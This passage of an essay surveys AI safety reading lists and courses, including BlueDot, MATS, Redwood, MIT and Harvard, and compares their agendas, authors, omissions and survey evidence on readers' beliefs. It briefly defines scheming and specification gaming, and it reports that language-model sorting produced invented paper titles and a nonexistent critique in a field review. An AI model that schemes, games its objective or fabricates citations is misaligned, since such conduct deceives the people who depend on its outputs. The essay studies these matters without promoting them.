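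Other copies are harder to recognise. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a syllabus in a Google document, opens with an optional week on machine learning for people who are "less familiar" with basic concepts "or who want to review the basics". Apart from one added word, the same phrases appear in Ngo's 2022 version, and both direct readers who want more depth to a section called *Learn More* at the end. Two people are unlikely to have written this independently. Ngo had marked the 2022 version as obsolete, and BlueDot had dropped the introductory week in June 2024 because it confused participants, but a group was still using adapted versions of both in spring 2025.

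Copying can keep an old version in use after its compilers have abandoned it. Toronto's fellowship, for example, ran while BlueDot was already replacing the alignment course. If researchers counted how many syllabi assign a text in a given year, the apparent support for older readings would partly reflect when each group made its copy.

Groups also change the readings they borrow from BlueDot when their members differ from BlueDot's applicants. One organiser who used the readings found that they didn't cover why AI safety matters in enough depth. BlueDot's applicants usually know that already, but many people had joined the local group out of a general interest in AI. The organiser planned to open the next round with a summary of Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, a core reading in the 2021 syllabus that BlueDot no longer assigns.

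The most thorough local revision comes from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that keeps the old name of BlueDot's course and assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. It has separate weeks on outer alignment (giving a system the right objective in training) and inner alignment (getting the system to adopt that objective). Ngo's 2021 version relied on the same distinction, but no unit title in BlueDot's 2026 course uses either term.

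MAIA's readings come from several periods. *Week 2* includes DeepMind's 2020 article on specification gaming (behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not its purpose), which was a core reading in Ngo's first syllabus. A later week combines a 2025 BlueDot explainer with recent papers on AI control. For that week, MAIA also recommends older work on scalable oversight, including a 2016 post by Christiano and an account of problems that researchers found in debate. That account was a core reading in 2022.

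Between spring and summer 2026, MAIA retitled its week on AI progress from "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" to "Trends & Timelines" but kept the description. This small edit shows that somebody reviewed the page within a few months. MAIA's members had access to BlueDot's current course and chose to keep some texts that BlueDot had dropped. That choice is better evidence that the texts are still worth reading than their presence in an unrevised copy would be.

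### Neurons that mix concepts

Interpretability is a test of how well the syllabus handles disputes among researchers about something it has taught. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI, was a core reading from 2021. It reported that some neurons in an image-classifying network responded to a single recognisable thing, such as a curve, while others responded to several unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

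A common explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can represent 512 concepts if each has its own neuron. If each concept corresponds to a pair of neurons, there are 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 possible pairs. The concepts remain distinguishable as long as only a few are active at once. But every neuron belongs to 511 pairs, so a researcher who looks at one neuron will see it respond to many unrelated things. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

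The idea became more prominent in the teaching material over time. The interpretability readings for Alignment 201, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, include two papers on it. In the last version of the alignment course before the redesign, the core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* included *Zoom In* and a popular explainer from the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the March 2024 round, participants also explored the output of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that researchers train to separate a model's mixed activity into a much larger set of features, each ideally representing one concept. The exercise makes most sense if individual neurons are hard to interpret.

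Enthusiasm for reverse-engineering AI systems had faded before anyone challenged the premise. Astral Codex Ten later described how researchers had early success with an artificially simple network, in which one combination of neurons represented God, but by 2024 and 2025 were confused again. BlueDot Impact's 2026 course reflects some of this disappointment. The Astral Codex Ten explainer is now optional in *Unit 4*, and a core reading calls the attempt to reverse-engineer AI systems misguided.

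Two publications challenged the premise in autumn 2026. Nick Cammarata (October 2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable and estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. Some neurons may still mix concepts, because Cammarata's estimate is for a single model and leaves about a tenth of its neurons unexplained, and Anthropic's finding would allow one neuron to serve different concepts on different occasions. But if the results hold more widely, the course presented a problem that affects a minority of neurons as a general obstacle.

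Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and was the first-named author of a follow-up collection among the optional readings in 2022, but he still questioned the older picture he had helped establish. People who only took the course, however, learned the idea from an introductory text and may not follow interpretability closely enough to hear that researchers now dispute it. BlueDot's ratings would not have revealed the problem, since interpretability was the highest-rated session in June 2024. A group that borrowed the alignment course in 2025 will keep assigning the older explanation until one of its organisers notices the new research and decides to change the list.

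## Researchers' lists, textbooks and rival courses compared by author and agenda

Many people who dislike the standard syllabus have written their own. Individual researchers and small organisations tend to be more open about their preferences than BlueDot or the Alignment Forum's staff, perhaps because nobody expects one team's list to represent the whole field. Comparing their lists shows which authors and agendas appear even when compilers have different aims, and which are missing from almost all of them.

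### MIRI's guide and a reader who followed it

Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (2015) told aspiring MIRI researchers what to study in agent foundations. Readers start with textbooks on subjects such as set theory, logic and probability, then choose an open problem, such as logical uncertainty. For example, someone may know exactly how a machine works but not have had time to work out which of two chutes a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot describe this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that people already know everything that follows from what they know.

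Another problem concerns an agent that values only diamonds and whose model of physics treats carbon atoms as basic. If it later learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may fail to find any carbon in its new model and start searching for "true carbon" that does not exist.

The guide was for people who had already accepted MIRI's approach. Soares wrote that it did not try to justify these topics, and referred readers who wanted reasons to other documents. Soares also told readers to skip any textbook they disliked, and admitted to recommending one on game theory without having read it, after hearing good things about it.

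MIRI changed little in the guide afterwards. Between mid-2015 and March 2019, its staff replaced two textbooks, added four works and removed one. A 2019 note directs newcomers to *Embedded Agency* first, and a 2022 note warns that the guide has had only light updates since 2015. When someone asked whether the guide was enough preparation for MIRI's newer research, a researcher who had joined in 2015 replied that he had read basically none of the books. He still endorsed the general advice to learn a lot of mathematics but offered no view on the choice of textbooks.

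In *Becoming Stronger*, a sequence of 22 posts that began in 2018, Alex Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) kept a public record of working through the guide. Early posts cover textbooks on set theory, artificial intelligence, linear algebra and statistics. Turner then went well beyond agent foundations, to differential equations, economics and eventually a manga guide to physiology.

Turner now works at Google DeepMind, mostly on experiments with language models, and has written a well-known attack on some of the main arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous. Turner ended up far from MIRI's agenda after following its guide for years, though a list followed that long ought to have more influence than one skimmed. This is only one case, and readers who gave up on the guide or came to agree with MIRI may have left no such record.

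### Lists from two fellowships

MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with alignment mentors, published a strategy curriculum for its winter 2023–24 programme. Reviewers had found that the previous summer's fellows were much better at planning their research than at explaining how it would help. MATS therefore arranged weekly discussions of questions such as how hard alignment is and whether regulation would reduce AI risk. The compilers assumed that fellows had already taken BlueDot's alignment course, and said they were not confident that their list was the best possible.

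Their notes on individual readings reveal more than the selection does. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is a core reading and *AGI Ruin* is optional, and in their notes they advise anyone with time for only one to read the reply. MIRI's collection and Ngo's 2022 syllabus treated the two posts differently, so a newcomer could learn about the dispute from either side, or both, depending on whose list they found.

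The compilers also assume in their notes that many fellows will already know Christiano's *What failure looks like*. They assigned it anyway because, as one of them put it, it "seems pretty fundamental to me". This comes close to calling the text canonical, since the compiler expects many newcomers to have read it and wants the rest to catch up.

A few authors are prominent in the first six weeks of MATS's reading list. Christiano is the first or only author of four of the roughly 36 core readings. Nick Bostrom has three, as does Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Christiano and Bostrom were also among the five most frequent authors in Ngo's 2021 syllabus. MATS's compilers chose readings with that syllabus's successor in mind, so the overlap is weaker evidence of the two authors' prominence than it would be if they had worked independently.

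Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* dates from 2026. Redwood, a non-profit best known for its work on AI control, used the list with fellows in its strategy programme. The compiler calls the selection "opinionated", says it concentrates on topics Redwood works on, and does not claim it is comprehensive. The list is close to a canon for one organisation, because it consists of readings whose ideas the compiler and colleagues use regularly.

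Its four core weeks cover forecasts of AI progress, how AI systems might come to seek power, AI control, and governance. Further readings cover subjects that most introductory courses leave out, such as making deals with AI systems, preventing coups, the moral status of AI, and the governance of space. Redwood's own researchers wrote most of the readings for the week on control. That makes sense for people about to work there, but a newcomer who found the list through a search and skipped the compiler's warning in the introduction could easily conclude that control is a quarter of the field.

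The compiler also calls the governance recommendations "significantly less confident" than the rest. Fellows have exercises in judging the readings, such as estimating how likely AI systems are to scheme, meaning to behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later.

At least five works are on both the MATS and Redwood lists, not counting different versions of Anthropic's safety policy:

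- Christiano's *What failure looks like*
- Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming
- a paper on AI control by Redwood researchers
- a Redwood essay making the case for control
- Tom Davidson's report on how fast AI might improve

MATS has about 55 different readings in its first six weeks, and five of them, roughly one in eleven, are also on Redwood's list. The music experiment would predict a small overlap, but the lists also have different purposes and are more than two years apart, which could explain it too. Two of the five shared works come from Redwood itself, and the compiler chose the other three from outside.

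### Courses and guides for neglected views

BlueDot no longer teaches agent foundations, but other organisations do. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group that builds resources for the field, made a guide called *Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment*. Its entry in the directory *Self-study* states openly that the guide is for thinkers who expect any solution able to cope with superintelligence to need precise proposals backed by strong theory.

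A second guide, the Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, asks participants to work on mathematical definitions of terms such as "wanting" and "agency". Its compilers want definitions that could also describe mechanisms in the human brain, which Soares did not ask for in 2015. They call the field "highly fragmented" and ask participants to bring scattered work together as well. Acknowledging the fragmentation is more candid than offering a tidy reading list, but bringing the work together is a hard task for a beginner.

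The directory's third option for theorists is a mathematical reading list by Vanessa Kosoy, who leads an agenda to base alignment on the theory of machine learning. Together, the three guides give a newcomer far more theory than one week of a general course could, but the newcomer has to know the subject exists before looking for them.

Lens Academy set out to teach the danger of advanced AI in more depth through a six-week course on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a comment on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, the founder says that this course was an experiment and that the organisation's other courses use dozens of separate texts. The founder does not think the book is perfect but finds its case for the risk of an AI takeover relatively compelling for beginners, and plans to add material about the wider field.

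Soares's 2015 guide covered the mathematics but didn't explain why readers should study it. The book he wrote with Yudkowsky ten years later explains the reasons at length and requires no mathematics. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Someone who takes Lens's course will therefore learn one argument well but little about the research that other people think could solve the problem.

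Using a single book lets each week's discussion build on earlier chapters and gives everyone in the group the same argument to discuss. But participants may mistake the book's account of the problem for the field's. Lens reduces this risk by having participants write down what they remember after each chapter, then which claims they doubt and what assumptions they noticed. These questions help them find weak points in the argument, but someone new to the subject may not think of the objections a critic would raise.

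*Key Phenomena in AI Risk*, a course from the non-profit Principles of Intelligence, takes almost the opposite approach. Its designers try to explain what could go wrong while staying largely neutral about how to fix it. They still have to choose which risks to explain, and the directory describes these as risks that arise when AI systems pursue goals badly matched to what people want.

### Textbooks and a Harvard course

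Textbook authors can write explanations that are missing from the literature. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, draws on established fields outside AI. It has chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, and covers malicious use as well as misalignment. A reader who starts with this book will first see AI as a dangerous technology to which lessons from earlier ones may apply.

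The *AI Safety Atlas*, from the French organisation CeSIA, aims to map what people in AI safety know, in an order where each idea prepares the reader for the next. This is closer to Kuhn's picture of a science textbook. Readers get a connected account without having to work out how forty posts by different people relate to one another, but the connections are the writers' own and may hide how much researchers disagree.

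Measurement and scale are the main themes of the 2025 course by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on safety at OpenAI. In his announcement, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Barak, 2025), he argues that once AI researchers can measure something they can usually improve it, and that safety is hard partly because behaviour such as cheating is hard to define. Students also ask whether each danger and each remedy will get better or worse as AI systems grow.

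Students applying to the Harvard course had to replicate a version of a result called emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They therefore began with evidence from a model they had trained, while Lens's participants begin with an argument about systems that do not exist yet.

The two courses also start from different beliefs about the danger. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, which the title of Lens's book contradicts. Barak also argues that alignment means reliable and reasonable compliance, not love for humanity, and that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. These are personal views, and the announcement presents a much wider range of opinion, with scenarios from stagnation to utopia and catastrophe.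 It also leaves open whether AI should follow instructions or have good values. If courses set people's early picture of the field, graduates of these two should disagree about how likely catastrophe is, even if they started with similar views.

### Five lists and the agendas they cover

Comparing lists by agenda requires first deciding what the agendas are. The fullest recent attempt is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which sorts the field into about 70 agendas. According to the review's *Methodology*, an agenda may be a set of projects with similar methods or similar aims, or the work of people connected to the same leaders. Some agendas are tightly organised, while others have no leader and the people working on them are hardly aware that they share an agenda.

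The table uses seven of the review's main headings:

- Black-box safety is work on how models behave, including training methods and control.
- White-box safety is interpretability.
- Safety by construction covers designs that would come with some assurance of safety from the start.
- "Make AI solve it" covers the use of AI systems to oversee or align other AI systems, including debate.
- Theory, which the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Theory* divides into nine agendas, includes agent foundations.
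- Multi-agent work is about the interactions of many AI systems and people.
- Evaluations are tests of what models can do or tend to do.

A list gets a "yes" if at least one core reading is mainly about an agenda under that heading. Harvard's announcement has questions instead of readings, so one question is enough. Optional readings do not count, because BlueDot found that few participants open them. Surveys of the whole field do not count either, because they would get a "yes" in every row. The table also leaves out adapted copies of BlueDot's syllabus, such as the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, since including them would count the same choices twice.

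| Heading in the Shallow Review | BlueDot, 2026 | MATS, 2023–24 | Redwood, 2026 | Harvard, 2025 | Lens Academy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| White-box safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Safety by construction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Make AI solve it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theory | No | No | No | No | No |
| Multi-agent work | Yes | No | No | No | No |
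| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most frequent core authors | Anthropic staff | Christiano, Bostrom, Karnofsky | Redwood staff | None listed | Yudkowsky, Soares |

Every list except Lens's covers black-box safety, evaluations and the use of AI to solve alignment. None of the five has a core reading on theory or on safety by construction. Their compilers work in different places and have different students in mind, so the shared gaps are harder to attribute to one person's taste. Compilers may think these agendas are less promising or too hard to teach in a few hours. They may also have little contact with the people who work on them.

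The lists differ much more in authors than in agendas. Christiano has four core readings at MATS and two at Redwood, but none in BlueDot's current course. Bostrom has none at Redwood or BlueDot. Yudkowsky co-wrote Lens's only book, but his work is optional at MATS and absent from Redwood's recommended readings. The people who dominated the first syllabus are still prominent on some lists, but a newcomer in 2026 could finish either BlueDot's or Redwood's core readings without encountering most of these writers.

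The method is crude because it gives one short article the same "yes" as a whole week. BlueDot's nine readings on interpretability therefore count no more than the one at MATS. Some answers also depend on judgement. Redwood recommends a post that predicts what will motivate AI systems, and someone who regarded informal predictions as theory would change Redwood's "no" to a "yes". Lens gets "no" in every row because its book is an argument about danger, which the headings don't cover. Its participants may still understand the case against several agendas better than people who have taken a course on them.

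The comparison also depends on the categories used. The review's compilers mostly leave out policy and misuse, so the table doesn't count the week that MATS and Redwood each spend on governance. They changed their main division from controlling versus understanding AI systems in 2024 to black-box versus white-box methods in 2025. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI drew up a different scheme and warned that it probably favoured the areas the researcher knew best.

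Some entries in the review are wrong. A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups it covers, reported that three of the group's publications were listed with working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not exist. The compilers had used language models for some of the sorting. Such errors matter to someone looking up a paper, but they are unlikely to change the field's broad headings.

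The review's compilers estimate that more than 500 people do iterative alignment, the routine training that makes language models behave as developers want, and that between 5 and 50 work on control. Redwood gives control a full week and has no core reading mainly about iterative alignment. Newcomers therefore cannot judge how many people work on a topic by the space it gets on such a list. A reading list need not reflect where people work, though, and the compiler may think control needs more people because so few work on it.

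### Present-day harms

None of the core readings on the MATS or Redwood lists is mainly about discrimination by AI systems already in use. Barak's questions include surveillance and privacy, and Hendrycks put ethics in the title of his textbook, so not everyone leaves such topics out. The Shallow Review defines AI safety as technical work on future systems, so it can't be used to detect the omission.

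Critics think this kind of omission distorts the field. In their *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that limiting the dangers of AI requires a sociotechnical approach. Such an approach examines AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Newcomers cannot learn it from reading lists that contain only technical and strategic work on future systems.

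The omission matches a division among researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then mapped who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the researchers' labels were assigned at random.

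Roytburg and Miller stress that a few people connect the two communities, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the general shape of the network. By their keyword measure, 51% of the authors they mapped had used terms from both fields, which does not fit well with two sealed communities.

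Reading lists also helped define the categories. Roytburg and Miller took some of their safety keywords from Hendrycks's introductory textbook, so a paper was more likely to count as safety research if it used the textbook's vocabulary. They also measured co-authorship rather than reading, so a compiler with no co-authors in ethics may still know its literature. Still, the division makes compilers less likely to hear from colleagues about good work on the other side.

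In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

Some of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models to classify research on discrimination as ethics and research on misalignment or catastrophic risk as safety, with only one main category per paper. A paper on racial bias would usually have gone under ethics, whatever its authors called it. The definitions do less to explain why almost no safety papers mention race even in passing, because a paper mainly about misalignment could still have discussed who would suffer from it.

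Roytburg and Miller describe objections from both sides. People in ethics object that work on speculative disasters takes talent and money from addressing harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised groups, while people on the engineering side complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Neither argument settles what belongs on a reading list, which takes up a few hours of a newcomer's time rather than a career. The list's title matters more, since readers wouldn't expect Redwood's list on "AI futurism" to cover hiring software, but could fairly expect a list presented as an introduction to AI safety as a whole to mention it.

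### Accidents and coordination

*If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that reading lists rely too much on writing from within the AI safety community and neglect older work on problems that AI shares with other fields. Its recommendations include Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), on why some systems are so complicated and tightly connected that better engineering cannot prevent every failure, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), on how rivals can reach agreements and make threats believable.

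For governance, the blogger suggests Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources without privatising them or handing control to a central authority. The blogger also asks readers to get practical experience, such as by using a leading model for about 20 hours of real work and logging its surprising failures. The post is one person's opinion, and the blogger expects readers to point out mistakes.

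The complaint is only partly right, because newcomers can find the older work, though mostly in textbooks, university courses and optional sections. Redwood's further readings include four chapters from two of Schelling's books, but fellows who do only the core weeks will not reach them. Hendrycks's textbook has chapters on accidents and collective action. Barak planned to ask what AI safety could learn from aviation and computer security, and required students to do an experiment before the first class.

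The post also shows which texts the blogger assumes everyone has read. These "classics" are Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, excerpts from Bostrom and an article on ten levels of alignment difficulty. The blogger adds that *Embedded Agency*, an essay by Christiano and two pieces by other theorists are on many lists. None of these texts is among Redwood's recommended readings, and of the classics only an excerpt from Bostrom is a core reading at MATS. The blogger may have had other lists in mind. A text may also keep its reputation as required reading after the larger programmes stop requiring it, in which case counting current assignments would miss part of the canon.

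### Counter-arguments

Redwood Research's compiler included good objections, which someone who wanted only to persuade would have left out. In the copy on Redwood's own blog, the optional readings on how AI systems might seek power include Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Redwood directs fellows to Turner's section on the counting argument and places it near the part of Carlsmith's report that sets out that argument.

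The counting argument is about which goals an AI system will end up with. A great many goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour would help it survive to pursue them later. Only a few goals are what the developers intended, so training seems more likely to produce one of the many. Turner replies that the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which one training selects. Far more neural networks could memorise their training examples than learn a rule that also works on new ones, yet trained networks usually learn such rules.

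One reading list for fellows includes both the main case for research on AI control and an essay against it, labelled "Counter". A fellow who reads both can weigh the argument instead of just learning its conclusion. MATS made a sceptical essay on AI regulation a core reading. Its optional texts include an article by Barak and a co-author arguing that AI will not take over the world by out-planning people, and an attack on the usual reasons for doing interpretability. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) includes Ege Erdil's argument that the most dramatic changes are still decades away.

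Most of these critics already belong to the field or work closely with people in it. They dispute forecasts or research methods, but seldom the idea that future AI systems are the right thing to worry about. Redwood includes an optional conversation with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform the world quickly, but there is nothing comparable from the critics in AI ethics. Newcomers will probably learn that alignment researchers disagree a great deal, but they probably won't hear from people who think the researchers chose the wrong subject.

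### How much a short list can hold

Compilers can reasonably defend most omissions on the grounds that their readers have little time. 80,000 Hours chose 11 readings for people who felt overwhelmed, and said that it did not agree with everything in them. Redwood's four core weeks take under 32 hours in total. One half-hour reading on each of the Shallow Review's 70 or so agendas would take about 35 hours, not counting any objections or explanation of why AI might be dangerous. In the time that BlueDot's current core readings take, a newcomer could spend roughly six minutes on each agenda.

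The shortage of time explains why every list omits most of the field, but not why several omit the same parts. If lack of room were the only reason, theory would probably appear on at least one of the four general lists in the table. Its absence from all four suggests that the compilers made the same judgement about what newcomers need, or that the lists share a source, since MATS designed its curriculum for people who had taken BlueDot's course.

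An omission does less harm when the compiler mentions it, as BlueDot did in 2024 with its closing note on agent foundations. Similarly, fellows who skip the essay still learn from Redwood's "Counter" label that somebody has argued against the organisation's main line of research. The label adds one line to the page and no required reading.

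## Reader ratings, knowledge surveys and follow-ups of course graduates

Several groups have surveyed readers and course graduates, mostly to find out whether they liked the texts, recognised the field's terms or went on to work in it. Hardly anyone has asked whether the readings changed readers' views of the research agendas.

### What machine-learning researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) describe a pilot study of about 28 machine-learning researchers. They chose the researchers at random from those who had papers at three leading conferences in 2021 and gave them all the same eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table orders the texts by a combination of the three ratings and shows the stage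 at which the researchers read each one.

| Overall place | Text | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (first posts) | Ways of thinking about future AI systems | 2 |
| 2= | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | What AI researchers say about the risks | 6 |
| 2= | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | The case for language researchers to take an interest | 1 |
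| 4= | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Common misconceptions | 7 |
| 4= | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | A short overview of the problem | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | An overview of research directions | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | How trained systems could become misaligned | 4 |
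| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | The argument that advanced AI is a serious danger | 3 |

The researchers tended to prefer technical texts by people in their own field. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

Gates and Burns think highly of the three lowest-rated texts and have the impression that people in effective altruism do too. Cotra's essay and part of the report behind Carlsmith's talk have both been core readings in the introductory course. If compilers had chosen these texts because they were the clearest for any reader, outsiders should have liked them better. But a text may suit students who have applied for a course much better than it suits published researchers.

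A difference of one place in the table means little. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the study calculated that if the two were equally popular, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both texts, so comparing each person's two scores might be more sensitive. Gates could not work out how to run such a comparison on all three ratings and published only summary figures and the raw data.

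Everyone also read the texts in the same order, so nobody can separate the effect of a text from the effect of its position. Another reader suspected that reading Carlsmith's argument first changes how someone reacts to everything they read afterwards, which is close to the worry that a canon fixes a newcomer's picture of the field. The study could have tested for this order effect by giving half of the researchers the texts in reverse.

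The researchers could see who had written each text, which may have helped the well-known writers. A commenter suggested swapping the names in a later study, since whether people find a claim insightful or speculative often depends on whether they respect the person making it. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the time, money or access to researchers to test it.

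A more serious objection is that the best-liked texts may say the least about extinction. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue most directly that AI poses such a risk. An article unrelated to AI risk could have ranked first on these three measures. The researchers may have disliked the conclusion itself. If so, a friendlier presentation would only hide it, and might draw people into work that does little to reduce the danger.

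Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, because it did well despite being about alignment and existential risk throughout. But it mostly reports what other researchers think, so viewers could find it informative without accepting the argument. Gates was also running the survey and had not yet paid the participants, although they seemed happy to criticise all the texts, including the talk. Several commenters wanted a question about how far each text had changed the reader's mind, and Gates acknowledged having no data on that.

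### Effects of a conversation

Earlier, in February and March 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 researchers in person, 92 of whom were selected from people who had submitted papers to two of the same conferences. They discussed when advanced AI might arrive and two standard arguments for concern. One is that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and the other is that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. The researchers disagreed about whether the arguments were sound. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

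Five or six months later, 51% said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures do not show which beliefs changed or in what direction, and people may have wanted to be kind to an interviewer they had liked. Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about something during the conversation, and 24 said they had. This result is weaker still because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their mind.

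Even so, the interviews are a reason to be careful about attributing a course's effects to its readings. An interviewer, unlike a text, can answer a person's particular objection. Thirty of the researchers said at some point that AI with broadly human abilities would never arrive, and nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might. In the four cases the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. The weekly discussions on an alignment course could likewise change people's minds even if the readings did not.

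### What experts know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how well they knew various technical terms. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

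Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though Field wrongly gives this in the abstract as the share who had heard of it. Their unfamiliarity is less striking beside the results for machine-learning terms, since 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how systems learn from examples. Many experts in one part of the subject therefore do not know the vocabulary of another.

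The survey shows that alignment's vocabulary had not yet spread far among AI researchers, even though anyone who had taken the introductory course would have met some of these terms. It cannot show how widely alignment researchers share the vocabulary, because only about ten respondents worked on safety, and most of those came from a single fellowship, which Field also attended.

People who knew the terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, a reading list might reduce it, but the correlations are weak. The largest, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and disagreement with the statement about turning AIs off, was 0.30, which accounts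 for about 9% of the variation in answers.

Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The few safety researchers in the sample know the terms, and nearly all of them reject the claim. They would produce some correlation in the whole sample even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else.

Field also ran an experiment that tested more directly whether texts change beliefs. People rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short, randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. One passage was from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which Gates and Burns had also used. Two others were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article on preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention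 existential risk.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible of the four, so people can find a text plausible without changing their opinions much. Texts may still affect opinion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal, and comparing two groups of that size would probably miss a half-point difference on the five-point scale. The passages also took under five minutes to read, whereas participants in the 2021 course had about two hours of reading a week for seven weeks.

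### Beliefs before and after

Opinions moved more at a public event in March 2026, where Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's answers to the same survey at the beginning and end of the event. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

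Newcomers raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate exposure and 3 among those with a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers than anyone else.

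Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relation to how much they already knew. Afterwards, those who had known less were more worried. This would happen if the first serious presentation of a subject influenced people more than later ones. But the survey ended that evening, so newcomers may have changed their minds back just as readily when they heard the next speaker. There was also no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only at the end, when people surprised by the talk might have been more inclined to answer "a little".

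Evidence from courses is less rigorous. In the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, 83 of the 168 participants filled in a feedback form that included a question about how their view of the risk had changed. Among respondents, 49% reported no change, 42% had become more concerned and 5% less concerned. The organisers asked only at the end, so people had to remember what they used to think. A few of those who had become more concerned mentioned finding few concrete routes to safety, which is a view about the research as well as the danger.

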